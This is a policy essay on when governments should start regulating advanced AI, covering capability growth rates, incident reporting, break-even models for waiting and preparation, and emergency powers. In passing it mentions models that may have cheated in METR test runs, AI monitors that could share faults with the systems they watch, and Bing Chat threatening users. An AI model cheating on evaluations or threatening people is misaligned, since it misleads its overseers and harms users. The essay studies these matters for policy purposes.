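Suppose that some danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a response that takes one year has to start when AI can complete 20-hour tasks. That is above the 16-hour limit of METR's earlier tests, so METR could not reliably have told planners when to start. A response that takes two years has to start when AI can complete 2.5-hour tasks. On METR's figures, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 2 hours and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 3.6 hours. The two-year response should therefore have begun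 by the summer of 2025, when 160-hour tasks would have seemed far off.

A capability jump can pass the signpost and the danger level at the same time. The warning lead time is then zero, and the warning gap is as long as the whole response. Cryptography may be a recent example. In December 2026, recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity led three US agencies and eight large companies to urge a rapid move to codes that quantum computers could not break. Thezvi reported this in *AI #197* while the details were still unclear. The US government had planned to finish most of that move by 2035. Replacing the codes means changing software and equipment in a huge number of organisations, so even strong urgency is unlikely to cut nine years to a few months.

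Some jumps in AI capability look sudden only to people outside the company. A company can watch its systems improve month by month while the government learns of the whole gain on release day. METR's evidence from Anthropic, for example, included three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. Regular reports on internal models would show officials the gains made before release. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends standard reports on measures such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, and says that existing reporting laws don't adequately cover this.

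The rules do set short deadlines for reporting incidents, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California gives developers 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's new law will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code allows two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These delays are negligible on the timescale of AI progress. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach. AI abilities can also rise steadily without causing an incident.

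Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that, for now, outside access to internal models depends largely on what companies allow. Anthropic has offered six METR staff access similar to an employee's. This access could give earlier warning than an 11-week visit, but Anthropic could withdraw it.

### Whether AI can speed up the response

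Governments can use AI too, so better systems might shorten responses as well as create dangers. How much they help depends on the stage.

In the recognition stage, AI can search far more activity than people can. METR already uses it to flag test runs in which a model may have cheated. Human reviewers check the flagged runs, however, and testing one model still takes at least one to two weeks. METR's experience with AI-designed tests shows that AI has been less useful for deciding what to look for. Officials would also have to trust an AI monitor that might have the same faults as the system it monitors.

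AI could help in the decision stage by summarising evidence, comparing options and updating emergency plans. There is some experimental evidence that it can help groups find common ground. But Congress already had detailed AI safety bills in July 2026 and failed to pass them for political reasons, so faster drafting would have made little difference.

AI could save the most time in the building stage, especially with software. Attackers and defenders can both use it to find flaws, as OpenAI did when it checked its own systems in September, but defenders also have to test a repair and persuade other people to install it. The imbalance is greater in biology. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while factories have to make the vaccine and nurses have to inject it. The effect stage may hardly change, since a vaccinated person still needs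 time to develop immunity.

The parts of a response that AI doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. In the crisis version of the utilities example, recognition and decision take a month each and building takes ten. If four of those ten months are design, programming and testing, and AI does this work five times as fast, the whole response takes 8.8 months instead of 12. Even if AI did the work instantly, the response would take 8 months.

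The same improvement in AI might also make the danger grow faster. If the doubling time stays at four months, the time horizon grows eightfold during a 12-month response. If the doubling time falls to two months, the time horizon grows 21-fold during the shorter 8.8-month response, so the engineers finish sooner but face more capable attackers. Early access to the best closed models could offset some of this by letting defenders find and repair many flaws in the four months before attackers can download something similar. It helps most with software that one company can update centrally, and least at utilities where engineers have to replace equipment by hand.

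## Waiting to regulate AI until a crisis or clearer evidence

If AI improves severalfold while a government prepares its response, the obvious remedy is to start preparing earlier. Many people think governments should instead wait, some for a crisis and others for clearer evidence, because starting early may waste money on a danger that never arrives or produce rules that prove wrong.

Some people want to wait for evidence before regulating AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, had joined colleagues in telling him that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes new kinds of regulation until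 researchers know how much danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all these statements to criticise the general approach, but caution that the people who made them do not always agree.

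Others expect little progress until a crisis makes it politically possible. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that binding international rules are close to impossible today because the United States and China put national advantage first and regulators know much less than the companies they would regulate. A crisis might briefly weaken the resistance, and the paper recommends that governments have responses ready for that moment. Hardly anyone openly defends waiting for a crisis with nothing prepared, but the claim that governments act within weeks often amounts to that in practice.

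A third group wants governments to prepare now but hold back most restrictions until certain conditions are met. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up staff, information and flexible legal powers while avoiding heavy rules. The Cato Institute proposes a similar structure, but mainly because it distrusts the government. It wants a narrow law that would let officials shut down a model only if the danger passes a clear threshold and a judge agrees.

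### What waiting can be worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when it makes sense to delay a decision, using the example of whether to develop wild land. Development can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still develop the land next year, after learning more about what it is worth wild or developed. Developing now gives up the chance to decide with that knowledge, so it makes sense only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by some margin.

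Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can't recover the money it spends on a factory has a reason to wait until the likely profit is well above the cost. The argument applies only when the future is uncertain, the firm can't recover the cost, and it is free to choose when to act.

AI regulation fits these conditions fairly well. A legislature can repeal a law, but by then companies have paid to comply, and an agency and its supporters may fight to keep the law. But AI developers also take irreversible steps. A company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them next year, but it can't get them back once they are published. Arrow and Fisher's argument was a reason to postpone developing the land, and releasing a powerful model is more like developing the land than requiring a safety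 report is. The value of waiting is therefore a reason for both governments and developers to avoid irreversible steps.

### When the investment takes years to build

The basic argument also assumes that an investment starts working as soon as the firm decides to make it. If so, the firm loses little by waiting, because it can enter the market as soon as conditions improve. But a firm that needs six years to build its factory will miss the first six years of high prices if it waits for them. If prices fall instead, a firm that started early may be able to abandon the project and limit its losses. More uncertainty makes very high prices more likely, and only a firm that has already started can benefit from them soon.

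Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found in 1996 that long building times can weaken uncertainty's usual effect of delaying investment, or even reverse it, so that a more uncertain firm invests sooner. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, found much the same for an electricity company facing unpredictable demand. The company pays for unused capacity if it builds too much and for shortages if it builds too little. With a one-year building time, greater uncertainty made it postpone new plants and build larger ones. With eight years, uncertainty had much less effect, and for plausible figures the company started slightly earlier and built smaller plants.

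Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, reports an error that affected all the numerical results in Bar-Ilan and Strange's 1996 paper, and argues that some of its conclusions have to change. Bar-Ilan and Strange already knew of the error. The general idea doesn't depend on those numbers, however. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, altered the model so that he could solve it with algebra. He found that uncertainty discouraged investment when the delay was short. When the delay was long enough, some uncertainty encouraged investment but a great deal discouraged it, and longer delays widened the range of uncertainty that encouraged it.

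*Investment with an arithmetic process and lags* (Bar-Ilan, 2000) found that the effect disappears in a simpler model where the firm can't abandon the project, so the length of the delay makes no difference to the best plan. A government can usually cancel a project halfway, as the Treasury did with its mortgage auctions in 2008, so the models that allow abandonment seem more relevant. But all these models concern firms that face the same building time whenever they start, while people who want to wait for a crisis claim that the building time will be shorter by then.

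### A break-even calculation

An invented example can test that claim. Suppose a danger from AI has a 0.3 probability of beginning in month 12 and otherwise never begins. Protection costs 10 billion dollars and takes 18 months to build. Each month of danger without protection costs $D$ billion dollars.

A government that starts now pays the 10 whatever happens and finishes in month 18. If the danger begins in month 12, people are unprotected for six months, so the expected cost is

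$$10 + 0.3 \times 6D = 10 + 1.8D$$

A government that waits pays for the protection only if the danger begins. Suppose the crisis then shortens the building work from 18 months to 12. People are unprotected for all 12 months, and the expected cost is

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 12D = 3 + 3.6D$$

Waiting saves 7 in building costs but adds $1.8D$ in expected harm, where $D$ is the damage from one unprotected month. Starting now is therefore cheaper when $D$ is above about 3.9, or roughly two-fifths of the full cost of the protection. This result depends heavily on how much the crisis speeds up the work.

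| Building time in a crisis | Expected cost of waiting | Starting now is cheaper if $D$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (no faster) | $3 + 5.4D$ | 1.9 |
| 12 months | $3 + 3.6D$ | 3.9 |
| 9 months | $3 + 2.7D$ | 7.8 |
| 6 months | $3 + 1.8D$ | Never |

If the crisis cuts the work to six months, the government that waited finishes in month 18, as does the government that started at once. It gets the same protection and might never have to pay for regulation, so waiting is always cheaper. In general, waiting loses no protection only if the crisis saves at least as much time as the government spent waiting, which here is 12 of the 18 months.

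The rule applies when there is no time to spare, as in this example. If the danger could not begin before month 24, the government could wait six months and still finish in time at its ordinary pace. Waiting until month 24 would be much worse than in the original example. Even if the crisis cut the work to six months, people would be unprotected during that time, whereas a government that started immediately would have finished before the danger began.

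The calculation so far treats building as all or nothing. Suppose instead that the government spends its 10 evenly over the 18 months and cancels the project in month 12 if the danger has not begun. By then it has spent about 6.7, and it spends the remaining 3.3 only if it needs the protection. The expected building cost falls from 10 to about 7.7, and starting now is cheaper than waiting once $D$ exceeds 2.6. The investment models include the same option to abandon, and *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* shows how to value it.

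### How much evidence is enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, would object to the figure of 0.3. They think estimating the probability of a disaster from very advanced AI is meaningless, because there is no past record to check the estimates against. But the example also works without choosing a probability in advance. If each unprotected month costs 10 and a crisis cuts building to 12 months, starting now is cheaper whenever the danger has more than about a 14 percent chance of occurring. Officials still have to judge whether the chance is above or below that level, and waiting doesn't avoid that judgement, because it makes sense only if they believe the chance is lower.

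Casper and colleagues' more practical complaint is that people who ask for more evidence often don't say how much would satisfy them. Bommasani and his co-authors did list four milestones, including a classification of the risks and research on how much AI adds to each. Casper and colleagues reply that existing work, such as a large public database of AI risks, arguably meets some of these already. Without a stated standard, a government can keep waiting no matter what it learns. A signpost would help by committing both sides in advance to what they would accept as a reason to act.

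The available evidence is also biased. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have legal reasons not to put problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help somebody sue them. Some of the evidence governments are waiting for may therefore not exist unless a law requires companies to record it.

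Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list their ingredients is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because the reports supply evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

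Developers might object that fifteen sets of paperwork are a heavy burden, or that the reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that reports that persuade legislators to go further will have served their purpose. The second reply is convincing, but the first is weaker for a company that has made no such promises. The reports are also useful only if the government employs people who can understand them.

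Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. They point out that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's article had business ties that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed them, but they don't make its argument wrong. The comparison is imperfect because by the mid-1960s doctors had large studies of people whom smoking had already killed, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The tobacco industry's history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show whether the evidence about AI is sufficient.

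The disagreement over reporting rules may be smaller than it looks. Bommasani and his co-authors themselves call for incident reporting and a registry, though they don't say what regulators should do about either. If more burdensome policies need stronger evidence, a light duty to report incidents needs very little, and the Medicare breach probably provides enough.

### Having a draft ready for the crisis

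Wilkinson and colleagues base their case for using a crisis on three past crises. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave the existing G20 a larger role, turned an older forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. All the major economies had suffered at once, experts understood how the panic had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act.

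The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to narrower changes. Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. The government later centralised its handling of such emergencies. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or the plans to act.

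Covid-19 did far more damage than either, yet it led to hardly any lasting international institutions or rules. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and often distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, and trusted experts and suitable institutions already exist. Three cases chosen for their variety can't show how often that happens, but the conditions are hard to meet. An attack that used an American company's model against one country would not harm the major powers equally, and it would encourage governments to blame each other. The COVID-19 case is also a reason not to assume that a larger disaster will produce a better response.

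They mainly recommend writing treaties in advance. Governments would settle the scope and main duties now, leave some parts adjustable to fit the crisis, and postpone the hardest arguments about enforcement. They cite an amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which was meant to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. A draft led by the United States was ready years before governments agreed on the change in Kigali in 2016. This is good evidence that a finished text saves time once governments want an agreement, but weaker evidence about crises, since no sudden disaster prompted the agreement.

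A draft treaty shortens the decision stage, but governments would still have to train inspectors and invent a way to verify what a data centre is doing. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise this and also ask for investment in monitoring tools, shutdown mechanisms and teams that could respond across borders. They would give the national AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in emergencies. A government that took all this advice would start work long before a crisis and wait only for agreement on binding rules.

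The danger remains that governments will act only after the crisis they needed to prevent, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. A financial crisis can at least lead to safer banks. If an AI system helped someone release a deadly virus, a well-drafted treaty could make a second attack less likely, but it would not help the people already infected.

### Building capacity before imposing duties

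Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid having to choose between regulating early and regulating late. Early rules can lock a bad design into law, and strict ones can drive developers to countries with less oversight. But competent institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may start too late. Winter and Bullock propose spending public money now on things that would be useful under many different rules, such as secure ways of sharing information with allies, staff who can test models before release, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute.

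The break-even example shows why this can be attractive. Suppose the government spends 2 of the 10 now on designs, contracts and a small trained team, and spends the other 8 only if the danger begins. If this preparation cuts the crisis building time from 12 months to 6, the expected cost is

$$2 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 6D = 4.4 + 1.8D$$

Preparing in advance is always cheaper than building everything now, and it is cheaper than waiting unprepared once $D$ exceeds about 0.8. It is also justified at much lower confidence in the danger. When $D$ is 10, preparing is better than waiting unprepared even if the chance of danger is only about 3 percent.

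The weak point is the assumption that spending a fifth of the money on preparation can save six months. If preparation saves only two months, the work still takes ten months and the expected cost is $4.4 + 3D$.

| Plan | Cost if $D = 1$ | Cost if $D = 3$ | Cost if $D = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 11.8 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| Wait, then build in 12 months | 6.6 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Prepare, then build in 10 months | 7.4 | 13.4 | 34.4 |
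| Prepare, then build in 6 months | 6.2 | 9.8 | 22.4 |

Modest preparation is then worse than waiting without preparing when the harm is small, and worse than building everything in advance when the harm is large. Whether a plan like Winter and Bullock's is best therefore depends on the task. A trained team and a signed contract might save months when hiring and buying cause most of the delay, but they would save much less if the equipment takes most of a year to make.

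Winter and Bullock also understate the burden of their plan. They say it would be negligible for companies, but their list includes mandatory testing before release as well as voluntary testing, and a mandatory test that takes weeks could delay a product. They also argue that, with so much at stake, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing. Taken literally, that would justify the heavy rules they want to avoid, since many supporters of those rules believe they would improve the odds.

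Imposing duties early can also entrench the largest companies. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that brings in $10 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by covering only developers that spend large sums on computing power. Casper and colleagues accept that spending is a poor measure of danger, but a badly placed threshold for simple reporting rules would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. A badly placed threshold for bans or licences could keep a competitor out of the market.

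Building capacity early has a different weakness, which is that governments often neglect capacity they are not using, as the United States did with its stockpile of masks. AI testers need routine work to stay competent, and models change so quickly that a team's skills would be out of date after an idle year. A modest duty on developers to submit models for testing would provide that work, so it may be hard to build good capacity without imposing any duties.

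### Who decides that the condition has been met

Any plan to hold powers in reserve needs a rule for when officials may use them. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance, with judicial limits and openness to prevent abuse. The Cato Institute worries much more about abuse. It sees the White House's treatment of Anthropic as a warning that officials will use broad powers arbitrarily, and it fears a president could shut down models whose answers he dislikes.

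Cato wants the law to require a judge's approval, name the agency in charge and state the criteria clearly. For a possible threshold, it points to a draft that Anthropic gave to legislators, which sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, want flexible definitions. Loose wording made the 2008 bank rescue faster, though the Treasury then spent the money in ways that legislators had not expected.

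A clear numerical threshold helps less than it seems, because officials can count deaths only after an attack. Before one, they have to predict whether a model would contribute to that many deaths, and experts will disagree. If a judge demands proof that the harm has occurred, the government can't act until after a crisis. Accepting test results instead would restore some of the discretion that Cato wants to remove. A reasonable compromise would be to specify the kinds of harm and the decision-maker in the statute, and let an agency update the technical tests that count as evidence.

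Requiring a judge's approval can add little delay, since courts already deal with urgent requests within a day or so. For a model on a company's own servers, an extra day is worth accepting to have a judge check thin evidence. The delay could matter a great deal if a developer were about to publish the weights, so a law might allow a short automatic hold while the judge considers the case.

Cato also suggests making companies pay for harm that their AI agents do. It says that employers are normally liable for harm an employee causes while doing the company's business, but not for harm an AI agent causes while doing the same work. Changing that would encourage companies to contain their agents without anyone having to predict the next accident. Liability would work less well for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

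### If no clear warning comes

A government that waits for evidence or a crisis assumes that something visible will happen before the worst harm does. Casper and colleagues doubt this, because many engineering disasters followed a long period in which everything seemed to work. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Its accident record gave no reason to ground it, and its successes made it easier to neglect engineers' warnings.

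Most things that work for years go on working, and a government can't prepare for every imagined disaster. That is a good reason not to ban a technology because of a story about what it might do. But the engineers who worried about *Challenger* had evidence. They had found damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights and knew that cold weather made the seals stiffer. Tests of AI models can provide the same kind of evidence, if governments are willing to treat a worrying result as a warning before anyone is hurt.

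A warning can also have little effect, as the Hugging Face attack did in Congress. In the break-even example, waiting worked tolerably well because everyone recognised the danger on the day it began. If nobody recognises it for six months, waiting leaves people unprotected for 18 months instead of 12, and starting now becomes the better choice once $D$ exceeds 1.9 instead of 3.9. If all the harm happens in the danger's first week, neither government has protection in time, because even the one that started at once won't have it ready until month 18. That government would have needed to start at least six months earlier or delay the danger until the protection was ready.
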